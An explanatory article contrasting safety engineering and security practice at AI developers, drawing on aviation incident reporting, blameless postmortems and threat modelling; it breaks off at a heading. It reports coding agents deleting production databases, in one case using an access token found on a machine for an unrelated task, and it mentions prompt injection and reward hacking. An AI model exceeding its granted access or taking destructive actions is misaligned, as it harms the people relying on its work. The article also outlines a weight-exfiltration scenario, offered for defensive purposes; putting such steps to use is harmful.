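# Safety Engineering and Security Practice in AI Development: Two Professional Cultures and Where They Clash

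## What do safety engineers and security practitioners each do, and why do AI developers employ both?

Safety engineers try to prevent unintended harm from failures, errors and unforeseen interactions. Their discipline has a long record in aviation, nuclear power and the chemical industry. Security practitioners protect systems and information against attacks by people or other agents. AI developers, the companies that train and release AI models, need both because a model can do damage by accident or because someone deliberately made it do so. Both groups want to reduce harm, but they disagree about what to write down after a failure and whom to tell.

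Safety engineers ask how a system can fail by accident, while security practitioners ask what an opponent would do. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, illustrate the difference with a message that Alice sends to Bob over a noisy line. Noise may corrupt the message m, so Alice also sends a checksum, S = CRC(m), a short number that anyone can compute from the message with a public formula. Bob checks whether the message he receives, m′, satisfies CRC(m′) = S, which catches most accidental errors. But Eve can intercept the message, alter it and compute a new checksum to match. To stop her, Alice needs a message authentication code, S = MAC(m, k), which depends on a secret key k that only Alice and Bob have.

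This example shows why the two occupations feel so differently about openness. Alice can publish everything about the checksum without making it less effective, because publication doesn't affect the noise, but the authentication code fails as soon as Eve learns k.

The two professions therefore use different tools, and *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), a proposal to give Chinese computer science separate words for safety and security, lists the usual ones. Safety engineers use failure modes and effects analysis, which examines what would happen if each part of a system failed, and fault trees, which trace an accident back to the events that could combine to cause it. Security practitioners write threat models (statements of who might attack, what they want, what they can do and where they could get in) and run penetration tests, which are authorised attempts to break into a defined system.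 Checking individual parts is not enough to ensure safety, because accidents can happen even when every component meets its specification. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) restates this central lesson of systems safety, the branch of safety engineering that studies whole systems.

### The basic terms

A hazard is a state of a system that can lead to harm under some conditions. Thomas (2013), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis*, defines it more strictly as a state that will lead to an accident when combined with a particular set of worst-case outside conditions. For example, a gas leak is a hazard even before anyone strikes a match. Risk is a judgement of how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

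A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could exploit, and a threat is whatever might exploit it. In daily use, security practitioners mostly mean threats from people, but the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is broader. One definition under its *vulnerability* entry includes weaknesses that a person or event may "accidentally trigger". Most of the definitions under its *threat* entry begin with "any circumstance or event" that could harm an organisation through its information systems, which can include a flooded server room.

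An incident is an event that caused harm or breached a rule meant to prevent harm. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Official definitions differ on whether a near miss counts as an incident. NIST's definition of a security incident, which the US preparedness agency ASPR reproduces, covers "actual or potential jeopardy" to a system, and even an imminent threat of breaking a security policy. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), written for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reserves "AI incident" for events that led to actual harm and classifies near misses as "AI hazards". So an intruder who reaches a model's servers and leaves without doing damage has caused a security incident, but at most an AI hazard under the OECD's definition. The OECD's hazard can also be an event, while a safety engineer's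 hazard is a state, and people from the two traditions can misunderstand each other for some time before noticing.

### One deleted database, two investigations

Suppose a car-rental firm has an AI customer-service agent, a model that can act through other software as well as answer questions. The firm lets the agent look up and change bookings. The agent then deletes the entire booking database, and the firm calls in a safety engineer and a security practitioner.

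| | Safety engineer | Security practitioner |
|---|---|---|
| Asks | Which conditions combined to let this happen? | Did someone make this happen, and are they still inside? |
| Preserves | The agent's instructions and actions, the settings at the time, the recollections of staff | Access logs, copies of disks, the history of every password and key involved |
| Shares | The full chain of causes, with anyone who runs a similar system | Signs of the intrusion, with a small trusted group |
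| Withholds | The names of people who made honest mistakes | The way in, until someone has closed it, and how much the defenders know |

A real deletion by a coding agent gives an idea of what the safety engineer would find. On 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car-rental businesses. The deletion took nine seconds and a single call to PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway.

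Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had not been told to delete anything. It was working on an unrelated problem when it found an access token, a string that works like a password, on the user's machine. The token gave access to the whole account. Railway offered narrower tokens, but Abdelwahab concedes that the set-up process did not make the choice obvious. Deleting the same data through Railway's dashboard would have left 48 hours to undo it, but deletion through the programming interface took effect at once and cascaded, so the backups looked unavailable too. A safety engineer would call each of these a contributing cause and would be wary of anyone who singled one out. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to the programming interface and delayed the deletion of backups as well.

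Accounts of the damage differ. A machine-written summary in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), records a 30-hour outage and significant data loss, but Abdelwahab reports that Railway recovered all the data. The monitor classifies the event as an incident because customers lost reservations and records, at least temporarily.

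A security practitioner would have started instead from the fact that the request carried a valid token, which doesn't establish who was behind it. An intruder might have copied the token, or planted an instruction in a text that the agent read, an attack called prompt injection. This suspicion is reasonable for a customer-service agent, since any customer can type to it. Until someone has ruled out an intruder, wiping the machine and restoring service destroys evidence, and a frank public account reveals what the defenders have noticed. Openness carried little risk here, because nothing in Railway's account suggests an intruder and Railway had changed the interface by the time it published.

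Openness also had value, because accidents of this sort recur. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* describes an earlier one, which the developer Alexey Grigorev made public in March. A Claude Code agent deleted the production database of DataTalks.Club while trying to clear up duplicates it had created. Safety engineers circulate blameless postmortems, which look for causes in the system without punishing the people involved, hoping that the next company will check its own tokens. Attacks recur too, but attackers can read published reports, so security practitioners pass threat intelligence, information about attackers' identities, methods and targets, to restricted groups.

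### Why one occupation cannot cover for the other

Railway's access control worked as designed but did not stop the agent, because the agent held a valid token. The 48-hour delay would have helped against an agent's mistake or a vandal, but not against a thief who copies the data without deleting it. Lin and colleagues give more examples of how safety and security depend on each other. An attacker who takes over a self-driving car can make it crash, so a security failure becomes a safety failure. Attackers can exploit a model's predictable bias. An emergency shutdown switch protects people only if outsiders cannot tamper with it. Fixes can also conflict, because making a model easier to inspect helps people debug it but may also help people attack it, and training a model to resist attacks can make it less accurate for ordinary users.

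Lin and colleagues distinguish safety from security by intent, assigning unintended harm to safety and deliberate attack to security. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, distinguishes them by the direction of the harm. Safety work keeps the system from harming its surroundings, and security work keeps the surroundings from harming the system. The two rules usually give the same answer, but they differ on misuse. If someone with malicious intent gets a chatbot to write malicious code, the first rule makes this a security matter. Khlaaf's rule makes it a safety matter, because the harm runs from the system to the world. Misuse is an important problem for AI developers, and neither occupation's textbooks settle who should be responsible for it.

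Older industries did not settle on definitions of "safety" and "security" either. *The SEMA referential framework* (Piètre-Cambacédès and Chaudet, 2010) compared definitions from the power grid, nuclear generation and telecommunications and found inconsistencies and overlaps. Spiekermann points out that many languages have one word for both, such as the German *Sicherheit* and the Spanish *seguridad*.

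### What a professional culture is

A professional culture consists of the habits, training and unwritten rules by which an occupation decides what counts as good work. The management scholar Edgar Schein explains in *Three Cultures of Management* why such a culture can resist the company around it. He distinguishes the cultures of operators, engineers and executives. Operators' culture develops locally in one organisation, while engineers share an education and a kind of working life with engineers elsewhere, and their reference group lies outside the organisation. Schein blames many failures of organisational learning on poor communication among the three groups, rather than on bad leaders or a natural dislike of change.

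Schein was writing about companies in general, so applying this to AI developers is a small inference. If a chief executive puts the security team and the reliability team under one manager, the security people still hold the same qualifications, go to the same conferences and expect their next job to come through people they met there. They may well care more about what those people would think of a careless disclosure than about the new organisation chart. The reliability engineers have their own peers outside the company, who think badly of a company that hides its outages.

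### Who works at an AI developer

At a large AI developer several groups have a hand in preventing harm:

- Alignment researchers work on making a model pursue what its developers and users intend. Their background is usually in machine learning.
- Security staff protect the company's systems and its customers' data, along with the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model and that a thief could copy.
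- Trust and safety staff write and enforce the rules on how people may use the service. Many learned the work moderating content on social media.
- Reliability engineers keep the service running and investigate outages. Of everyone here their habits come closest to those of safety engineering.
- Lawyers work out what the company must disclose, and worry about what a court might later make of a candid document.

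They need not include anyone trained in aviation or nuclear safety. Lin and colleagues name safety engineers separately in their list of people a developer should bring together, alongside cybersecurity experts, ethicists, legal professionals and social scientists. The list is a recommendation and does not describe any company's actual staff.

### What "AI safety" means

The absence is easy to miss because many people at AI developers have "safety" in their job title. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the field of AI safety to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines far more capable than people. Lin and colleagues date the early concerns from the mid-2000s, when the main worry was alignment, or whether such machines would stay beneficial and controllable. In 2016 Dario Amodei and colleagues turned this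 worry into a research programme in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Its five problems included reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing the task the score is meant to measure. They wrote of preventing "accidents", a safety engineer's word, but many of the people who took up the programme came from machine learning and had no experience of hazard analysis.

The meaning of "AI safety" has kept broadening. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes a field that began with alignment and now also includes technical work on governance and some system safety. Lin and colleagues note that the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 also includes malicious use, so much of security falls under its definition of safety. They would rather keep "AI safety" for unintended harm.

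Khlaaf argues that value alignment, meaning that a system does what people want of it, is what engineers already call meeting requirements. Safety work starts from the harm a system can do while meeting its requirements. In Khlaaf's example, an automated car is required to take the appropriate lane for its next turn. The matching safety requirement forbids it to cross a lane boundary if that would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car could take the appropriate lane every time and still cause a collision. Khlaaf therefore does not count alignment as part of safety, while Lin and colleagues put it at the top of their list of safety topics.

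Khlaaf seems right about systems like the booking agent, which can do exactly what one customer wants and ruin another customer's holiday. The argument is weaker for a highly autonomous model that might pursue aims nobody gave it. In that case, the wrong aim is a hazard in the ordinary engineering sense, a state that can lead to harm, and alignment research is one way to remove it.

The gap in training is clearest where AI researchers borrow a method from safety engineering. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. The British nuclear industry adopted the idea in 1965. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines the safety cases that alignment researchers have drafted for advanced models. Most focus on the moment of release and argue, in effect, that the developer looked for dangerous behaviour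 and found none. Aircraft makers also test, but they argue that planes are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". The paper also describes a template in which the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks rests directly on evidence, with no argument to connect the two.

These critics have a stake in defending their own discipline. Khlaaf, who shares much of their outlook, concedes that several of its standard techniques do not carry over to machine learning. A model's design determines how it learns, not what it learns, so inspecting the design can't settle how the model will behave. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) also objects to folding the whole field into safety engineering, because many projects that prevent harm from AI use no recognisable engineering method. Much of the work of a developer's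 lawyers and trust and safety staff would fit that description.

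## How does safety engineering learn from failures?

Safety engineers learn from failures in a cycle, which aviation has developed further than most industries. People report failures and near misses, and those who receive the reports protect them from punishment so that others will report too. Investigators work out what happened, looking for causes in equipment, procedures and management as well as in individuals' actions. They publish their findings and recommendations, and someone later checks whether the recommendations were carried out.

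In 1974 the American version of this cycle stopped after the first step. A United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. Six weeks later, on 1 December, the crew of TWA Flight 514 misunderstood the same clearance in the same place, descended too early and hit the mountaintop. All 92 people on board died (NASA, 2021).

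### Reporting to someone who cannot punish

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, first tried to collect such reports itself. Its programme opened in 1975 and received no reports in six months, according to the pilots' association AOPA. It had asked pilots to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. The airline pilots' union argued that someone other than the FAA had to receive the reports. It proposed NASA, which employed researchers on human error and had no power over pilots. NASA opened the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in April 1976 with FAA funding.

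NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the agency handles aviation safety reports, which anyone who works in aviation can send. Reporters put their name and address on an identification strip at the top of the form. Two analysts read each report within five working days, and one may phone the reporter to clarify details. NASA then returns the strip to the reporter as proof that they reported, removes everything else that could identify anyone, and destroys the original. The most useful reports go into a public database. If a report describes a continuing hazard, the analysts alert whoever can fix it. After a 2023 alert about taxiway markings in Los Angeles, the airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway's edge.

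The FAA's regulations bar it from using these reports to punish anyone, except where they concern accidents or crimes. But the FAA may learn of the same event from radar records or a controller, and then the reporter can produce the returned strip. The FAA will waive the penalty on four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the person lacked the competence to fly or do the job.
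- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of the time when they should have noticed it.

The waiver covers only the fine or the suspension. The FAA can still record that the pilot broke a rule, and under the third condition, that finding can disqualify the pilot from the next waiver.

NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million since 1976. It has issued about 8,150 alerts (roughly one for every 280 reports) but can't order anyone to act on them.

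### Investigation without liability

A different body, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), investigates accidents. Congress took the board out of the Department of Transportation in 1974. NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025) explains that an honest investigation may have to criticise the department, which regulates and operates much of the transport system. The US Code of Federal Regulations (2022) describes the board's investigations as "fact-finding proceedings with no adverse parties" and says that they do not determine liability or blame. Investigators can issue subpoenas and have first access to the wreckage. They may invite the manufacturer and the airline to supply technical experts, but these companies may not send lawyers or anyone who represents insurers or claimants. A federal statute also keeps the board's report out of lawsuits for damages, so courts must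 use other evidence to decide who pays.

The same principle applies internationally under Annex 13 of the Chicago Convention, the treaty that governs civil aviation. According to IATA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a Glance* (2026), investigators send out a preliminary factual report within 30 days and publish a final one within twelve months. If they need longer, they publish a statement on each anniversary. The United States government later borrowed the idea of an independent investigator for its Cyber Safety Review Board.

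This changes what investigators look for, even when one worker's slip is the obvious explanation. In January 2024, a panel called a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 in flight. Four bolts had been missing since the aircraft left the factory. Rather than blaming whoever left them out, the NTSB found that Boeing had failed to provide the training, guidance and oversight its staff needed to follow its procedure for removing parts, and that the FAA's inspections had failed to make Boeing fix a recurring problem.

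An air traffic controller was an obvious candidate for blame after an army helicopter and an airliner collided in the dark over Washington on 29 January 2025, killing 67 people. He was handling both helicopters and aeroplanes that night, and Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, reports that he had felt "a little overwhelmed" some minutes before the collision. Shortly before the aircraft hit, he told the helicopter to pass behind the airliner, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone key for 0.8 seconds and blocked the crucial part of the instruction.

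The investigators also asked why so much depended on one transmission. The helicopter route passed beneath the approach to a runway, and a helicopter over the riverbank at the highest recommended altitude would be about 75 feet below a landing aeroplane. Pilots in the helicopter's battalion had assumed that the published altitudes kept them clear of airliners, and the chart had no warning to the contrary. The FAA's rules required annual reviews of such routes, but the agency could not produce records of any. The NTSB's statement of the probable cause therefore begins with the FAA's placement of the route.

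Warnings had reached the regulator before the 2025 collision, unlike in 1974, when the warning never reached the people who needed it. The board's chair, Jennifer Homendy, said that a voluntary reporting system held 15,214 cases of helicopters and commercial aircraft coming close together near the airport in just over three years. FlightGlobal quotes her as saying that the FAA "could have used" that data "any time". Controllers at the airport had also raised concerns, and NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) found that the FAA did not act on them.

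The last step of the cycle is meant to catch such inaction. The NTSB cannot compel anyone to follow its recommendations, so it grades every response and publishes the grades. On 11 March 2025 it urged the FAA to close part of the helicopter route whenever aircraft were using the runway. Three days later the FAA removed that part from the charts, and the board closed the recommendation, noting that the FAA had done more than it asked. Recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations that the board has closed. That figure overstates how often recipients comply, because it leaves out recommendations that are still open. At the end of 2025 the board rated the response unacceptable on 197 open recommendations to federal transport agencies and the Coast Guard, 60 of them addressed to the FAA.

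### Just culture

The waiver for ASRS reporters protects honest mistakes but not deliberate violations. James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error, turned this distinction into a general principle in *Managing the Risks of Organizational Accidents* (1997). In a just culture, as he describes it, people trust that they can report errors safely and also know where the line is between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour.

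Reason offers a series of questions for finding that line. Did the person intend the harm? Were they under the influence of drugs or alcohol? Did they knowingly break a safe operating procedure, and was that procedure workable and correct? Would a colleague with similar training have done the same in the same situation? If the answer to this last question, known as the substitution test, is probably yes, punishing the individual achieves little because the next person in the job is likely to make the same error.

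Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has also flown airliners, thinks these questions overlook the difficulty of drawing a line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. In *Just Culture*, first published in 2007, Dekker argues that people draw this line after they know the outcome, and that a bad outcome makes an ordinary decision look reckless. Dekker therefore thinks organisations should settle who draws the line, and whether that person understands the work, before they argue about where it goes. In later editions, Dekker replaces the questions about rules and penalties by asking who was hurt, what they need, and who has an obligation to provide it.

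The Washington helicopter is a good test of the disagreement. Army procedure prohibited crews from changing the mode of their transponder, the device that answers radar, during flight. This crew changed it anyway, and Homendy said they probably wanted to make the helicopter more visible to controllers and other aircraft before entering busy airspace. The transponder then failed to broadcast. The NTSB recommended changing the rule. Reason's questions include whether the procedure was sensible, so they can lead to the same answer, but only if the person asking is willing to conclude that it wasn't, and Dekker is right that a great deal depends on who that person is.

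### From the cockpit to the server room

John Allspaw brought these ideas to a wide audience in software with a 2012 essay for the engineering blog of Etsy, an online marketplace. *Learning from Failure at Etsy*, now also on the blog Kitchen Soap, uses Dekker's term "Bad Apple Theory" for the belief that a company can eliminate errors by removing the people who make them.

Allspaw argues against punishment mostly because engineers who expect a reprimand leave out details. Managers then know less about how people actually do the work, conditions that could cause the next failure go unnoticed, errors become more likely, and someone else gets punished. To break this cycle, Etsy let engineers describe without fear of punishment what they did and when, what effects they saw, what they expected, what they assumed, and how they understood events as they unfolded. The investigators want to know why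 the action made sense at the time. Allspaw calls that explanation the "second story"; the first story is that somebody made a mistake.

Google did much to standardise the postmortem in its handbook *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016). The handbook tells teams to decide in advance which events require one, such as any loss of data or an outage that a person noticed before monitoring detected it. It also tells them to have colleagues review each document and to assign an owner to every repair.

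Suppose the car-rental firm from the earlier example has an outage one Saturday, this time with no AI agent involved. A postmortem that follows Google's pattern might contain the following.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Summary | The booking site rejected every payment for 47 minutes. |
| Impact | 310 customers could not pay. The firm lost no data. |
| Timeline | 10:04: an engineer replaces a payment key and payments start to fail. 10:31: a customer telephones. 10:38: the engineer on call finds the new key. 10:51: the old key is back and payments resume. |
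| Contributing causes | The test and live servers show identical screens. The script that replaces keys does not name the server it will change. The alarm checks whether the site loads, not whether payments succeed. |
| What went well | The call centre knew whom to contact. |
| Where the firm was lucky | The old key still worked. It would have expired on Monday. |
| Repairs | Make the script ask for the server's name (platform team, two weeks). Add an alarm for failed payments (payments team, three weeks). |

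The entry on luck records a near miss inside the incident. Two days later the same slip would have caused a much longer outage.

A first draft might have said, "The engineer carelessly changed the key on the live server and nobody noticed for half an hour." The only repair this suggests is a more careful engineer. A causal version would read, "The engineer changed the key on the live server, believing it to be the test server, because the two screens look the same; no alarm covers payments, so the firm learned of the failure from a customer 27 minutes later." This version still makes clear that the engineer changed the key, and it points to both repairs in the table.

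### The evidence

There is good evidence that people report more when they do not expect punishment. The FAA's own programme received no reports in six months, while ASRS took in about 400 a month from its first days. The FAA strengthened the immunity at the same time as NASA took over, so the comparison can't show which change mattered more. In 2001, Denmark passed a law that protected air traffic controllers who reported their errors. Reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, according to Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg of Naviair, the Danish air traffic service. But the law also made reporting compulsory, which must account for some of the rise.

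It is much harder to show that the extra reports reduce harm. NASA concedes that the number of accidents ASRS has prevented is "unknowable". Flying has become far safer since 1976, but engines, navigation and training improved over the same period. Allspaw's essay offers reasoning and experience from one company but no measurements.

People also can't judge safety from the number of reports. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) covers a voluntary reporting scheme that the foundation runs for charter operators, where monthly reports fell from 210 in January to 146 in June. ACSF suggests better compliance and quieter seasons as reasons, but adds that people may have been reporting less. The US Air Force's transport arm expected 543 reports in its own scheme in fiscal 2025, down from 688 the year before, and The Mobility Forum's *Why Are Aviation Safety Action Program Submissions Declining?*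 (2026) treats the fall as a concern. In hospitals, Amy Edmondson found in 1996 that nursing units with better leadership had higher rates of detected drug errors, probably because their nurses were more willing to talk about them.

Much of the enthusiasm for studying near misses goes back to a ratio that Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931). He wrote that for every accident causing a major injury, there were 29 causing minor injuries and 300 causing none. Many safety managers concluded that reducing the small events would reduce the serious ones in proportion. Fred Manuele, a safety consultant, reviewed Heinrich's work in 2011 and could not find the records behind the numbers. The conclusion has also failed in practice. BP's refinery at Texas City had a good record on personal injuries before 2005, when a tower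 was overfilled with flammable liquid and the resulting explosion killed 15 people. Measures that prevent slips and falls do not prevent that kind of accident, and the panel that later reviewed BP's refineries criticised the company for treating the injury record as a sign that its processes were safe.

Even the count of near misses depends on the definition, and Gizmodo reports that the FAA has no standard definition of a close-proximity event. Besides the 15,214 reported events near Washington, the NTSB used flight-tracking data to count encounters on two helicopter routes over a longer period. It found 4,067 in which the aircraft came within 1,000 feet of each other and 348 in which they came within 500 feet.

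Whether or not Heinrich's ratio holds, a near miss is informative when it shares a mechanism with the accident that people fear. The United crew misread the clearance in the same way as the TWA crew, whose crash killed everyone on board, and the encounters near Washington were the same kind of event as the collision.

### Do managers escape?

If investigators always attribute failures to the system, it may seem that nobody who runs the system is accountable for them. For example, a postmortem might list an engineer's mistake and three contributing causes without mentioning the manager who refused to pay for a better alarm.

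Dekker replies that people can be held accountable without being blamed. They are accountable when they have to explain what they did and help repair the damage, and this applies to managers as much as to engineers. Code for America's *From Accident to Investment* calls this "forward-looking accountability". Allspaw likewise expects engineers who made an error to help design the remedy and teach colleagues how to avoid the same mistake.

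This works as a principle, but it needs an investigator who can trace causes up to managers and regulators. The NTSB could name Boeing's management and the FAA because it answers to neither. People who write internal postmortems usually work for the managers whose decisions they would have to describe, and a promise not to punish engineers doesn't help them much if they are reluctant to criticise the budget. The objection is therefore stronger in software than in aviation.

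Blame can also fall on the person nearest to a failure, even if they barely controlled the system. *Unsafe at any AUC* borrows the term "moral crumple zone" for such a person and gives the example of the safety driver in the Uber test car that killed someone in 2018. Prosecutors charged the driver, although the automated system had also failed to recognise the victim, and people are poor at staying alert while a machine does the work.

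### Why a company cannot install a safety culture

*Unsafe at any AUC* warns against expecting much from the postmortem template alone, though an AI developer could adopt it this week. Citing the sociologist Susan Silbey, it argues that engineers tend to treat culture like an operating system they can install to get a predictable result. Culture affects which actions people regard as legitimate, but it does not make those actions happen. A junior pilot's willingness to overrule a captain, for example, will only help if the airline has already accepted that it will sometimes lose money on a cancelled flight.

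The paper's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. Engineers warned repeatedly against launching in the cold, so the culture did permit dissent, but their warnings did not stop the launch. Appointing an official critic may not help either, since in experiments on group decisions, a devil's advocate has little effect when the others know the dissent is only a role. In a less familiar case, risk staff at Silicon Valley Bank ran a stress test which showed that rising interest rates would hurt the bank. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its model, and about two and a half years later it collapsed after interest rates rose. The paper argues that what matters is whether an organisation has agreed beforehand to treat a given concern as decisive, so that nobody has to win the argument again each time.

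David Manheim, who has written on safety culture in AI, sees further obstacles to it. A safety culture usually depends on agreement about the dangers, which people in AI lack. Pilots and plant operators are exposed to the risks they manage, while the worst risks from AI are rare, lie in the future or fall mostly on outsiders. Other industries maintain their safety habits through checklists and drills for present dangers, but few AI risks suit such routines. AI companies also inherited norms from academic research, where people value openness but show little concern for the consequences of their own work, and from start-ups, where people move fast.

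Some of Manheim's argument applies less to everyday failures. Developers get frequent and embarrassing feedback when agents delete databases, and a checklist for access tokens is easy to write. The argument is stronger for rare catastrophes, because a company can't build habits around events it has never experienced. Manheim suggests replacing routine with audits, deliberate searches for future risks and adversarial testing, but also expects audits to turn into box-ticking in companies where people don't already care about safety, which are the companies that most need them.

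## Why does security practice keep secrets, and what does it share?

Security practitioners keep secrets mainly because computer intruders read what defenders publish and change their methods. A fatigue crack in an aircraft wing grows at the same rate whether or not investigators publish what they know about it. *Learning from Cyber Incidents* (Knake, Shostack and Wheeler, 2021), a report on a Harvard workshop about adapting aviation's methods to cybersecurity, concedes that attackers may learn as much from a review as defenders do. It also describes difficulties that crash investigators rarely face. Intruders delete evidence, and even when investigators find the defence that failed, they can't be sure that a better one would have stopped an intruder who could try another way in.

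But attackers need time to change their methods. In February 2013 the American security company Mandiant identified a hacking group as a unit of the Chinese army and published more than 3,000 technical signs of its presence. The group went quiet, but about three months later, according to The New York Times, it was attacking American targets again with different techniques. Defenders had gained a few months and learned a good deal about the group, but many of the signs were now less useful. Outsiders can't judge whether publishing was the better choice, because they don't know what Mandiant could have learned by continuing to watch in secret.

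### Which secrets are worth keeping

Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist, proposed the standard test in an 1883 article on military ciphers. A cipher should stay safe even if the enemy learns everything about it except the key. He reasoned that an army can change a key quickly but cannot easily replace a system that thousands of soldiers use, and that a system so many people handle will not stay secret for long. Alice's authentication code passes this test because only the key is secret.

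The Dutch company NXP kept secret the cipher in its Mifare Classic, a contactless card for public transport and office doors. In 2007 and 2008, researchers worked out the cipher from the chips and found it weak, with keys only 48 bits long. NXP asked a Dutch court to stop a team at Radboud University from publishing. The court refused, reasoning that any damage would come from the flaws in the card rather than from the article. The main effect of the secrecy had been to keep independent experts from finding the weakness before NXP's customers installed the cards.

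One way to apply the test is to ask how hard a leak would be to repair. Replacing a stolen password takes minutes. Responders who are tracking an intruder need to hide what they have noticed, but only until they have shut the intruder out. If a leak would force a company to redesign its product, the secrecy was probably hiding a weak design. Kerckhoffs's principle does not require companies to publish everything. Many sensibly keep their network plans private because intruders are slower without them, but it is a mistake to depend on that delay.

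### Modelling a thief of model weights

A threat model makes these judgements specific. Suppose an AI developer has trained a model with one trillion parameters and stores each in two bytes. The asset to protect is then a two-terabyte file. A thief who copies it can run the model without the developer's monitoring and train away its safeguards. The developer's own copy keeps working, so there is no outage to alert the developer to the theft.

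The developer must next decide which adversary to plan for. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, sorts attackers into five levels, from amateurs to the most capable state operations, and describes 38 ways to get at weights. Suppose the developer chooses a state-backed group that wants the model for its own use. The group can buy knowledge of software flaws unknown to the software's makers, wait for months, and possibly recruit an employee.

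The group might begin by sending a researcher a fake job offer with an attachment that gives it control of the researcher's laptop. There it finds credentials for the servers that hold the weights. It logs in as the researcher, copies the weights and sends them out in pieces that resemble ordinary backups.

Each step gives the defenders a chance to detect the theft. The researcher's account connects from an unfamiliar machine, reads files the researcher has never needed and sends out a great deal of data. The file's size also helps the defenders because it slows the transfer. Two terabytes takes about four and a half hours to send at one gigabit per second. If the developer limits outgoing traffic from those servers to 10 megabits per second, the transfer takes more than 18 days. The thief can cut that to under five days by storing each parameter in half a byte instead of two, but the lower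 precision makes the stolen model somewhat worse.

Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had introduced limits of this kind. It could disclose them because a limit on traffic slows down even a thief who knows about it. But a thief who knows what volume of traffic triggers an alarm can stay below it. A developer can therefore disclose that the limit exists and keep the alarm's settings private.

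This way of thinking treats probability differently from a fault tree. If two independent faults are equally likely to cause an accident, removing one roughly halves the risk. But closing one of a thief's two equally good routes may achieve very little, because the thief can take the other.

Practitioners can look up attack routes in ATT&CK, a free catalogue of what real intruders have done, published by the American non-profit MITRE. It sorts intruders' methods by purpose, such as getting in, stealing credentials or sending data out, and names groups known to have used each method. Phishing is entry T1566, and the use of valid accounts is T1078. Defenders go through the entries and ask which methods they would notice. Attackers can read the catalogue too, but it mostly describes methods already in use.

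### Sharing within limits

Organisations usually limit sensitive information to people whose work requires it, a rule called need-to-know access. When sharing information with other organisations, practitioners use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels that show how far recipients may pass it on. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains the protocol. If an intruder had made the car-rental firm's agent delete the bookings, the firm might use the labels as follows.

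| Label | Who may see the information | What the firm might share |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who receive it | The intruder is still inside and is using a particular employee's account |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need it | The weak point at a supplier that both firms use |
| AMBER | The same people, plus clients who need it | Signs that would show a client whether the intruder has reached its systems too |
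| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | The wording of the planted instruction that deceived the agent |
| CLEAR | Anyone | Advice to give agents narrower access tokens |

The labels have no legal force of their own. People follow them mainly because colleagues stop confiding in anyone who doesn't.

Many industries also run sharing centres, known in the United States as Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, where competitors exchange warnings. One of them serves state and local governments, which have had to handle more of their own defence since federal support changed, according to SC Media's *Center for Internet Security partners with OpenAI for AI cybersecurity pilot* (2026). AI developers are joining similar arrangements. In July 2026 the White House announced a group in which they and providers of essential services would share information about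 vulnerabilities, according to Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

Much of what the centres share is indicators of compromise, which are traces such as the internet address an intruder used or the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. An intruder can change an address in minutes, so an indicator loses much of its value once the intruder knows defenders have it.

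Attribution, the judgement of who carried out an attack, is harder to share because the evidence may reveal how the investigators got it. In December 2014 the FBI blamed North Korea for an attack on the film company Sony Pictures but withheld some of its evidence to protect its sources. Several independent researchers doubted the conclusion. A month later, The New York Times reported that American intelligence had already been inside North Korea's networks. Publishing that evidence might have persuaded the doubters, but it would also have helped North Korea find the intrusion.

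American companies share cyber threat information more readily when the law protects them from being sued for it. A 2015 statute gives them this protection, but *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in early November that a stopgap kept the statute in force only until 11 December. Banks and utilities want it extended to 2035. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) attributes the delay to Senator Rand Paul, who wants any long-term renewal to include a provision on speech.

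### An NTSB for computer security

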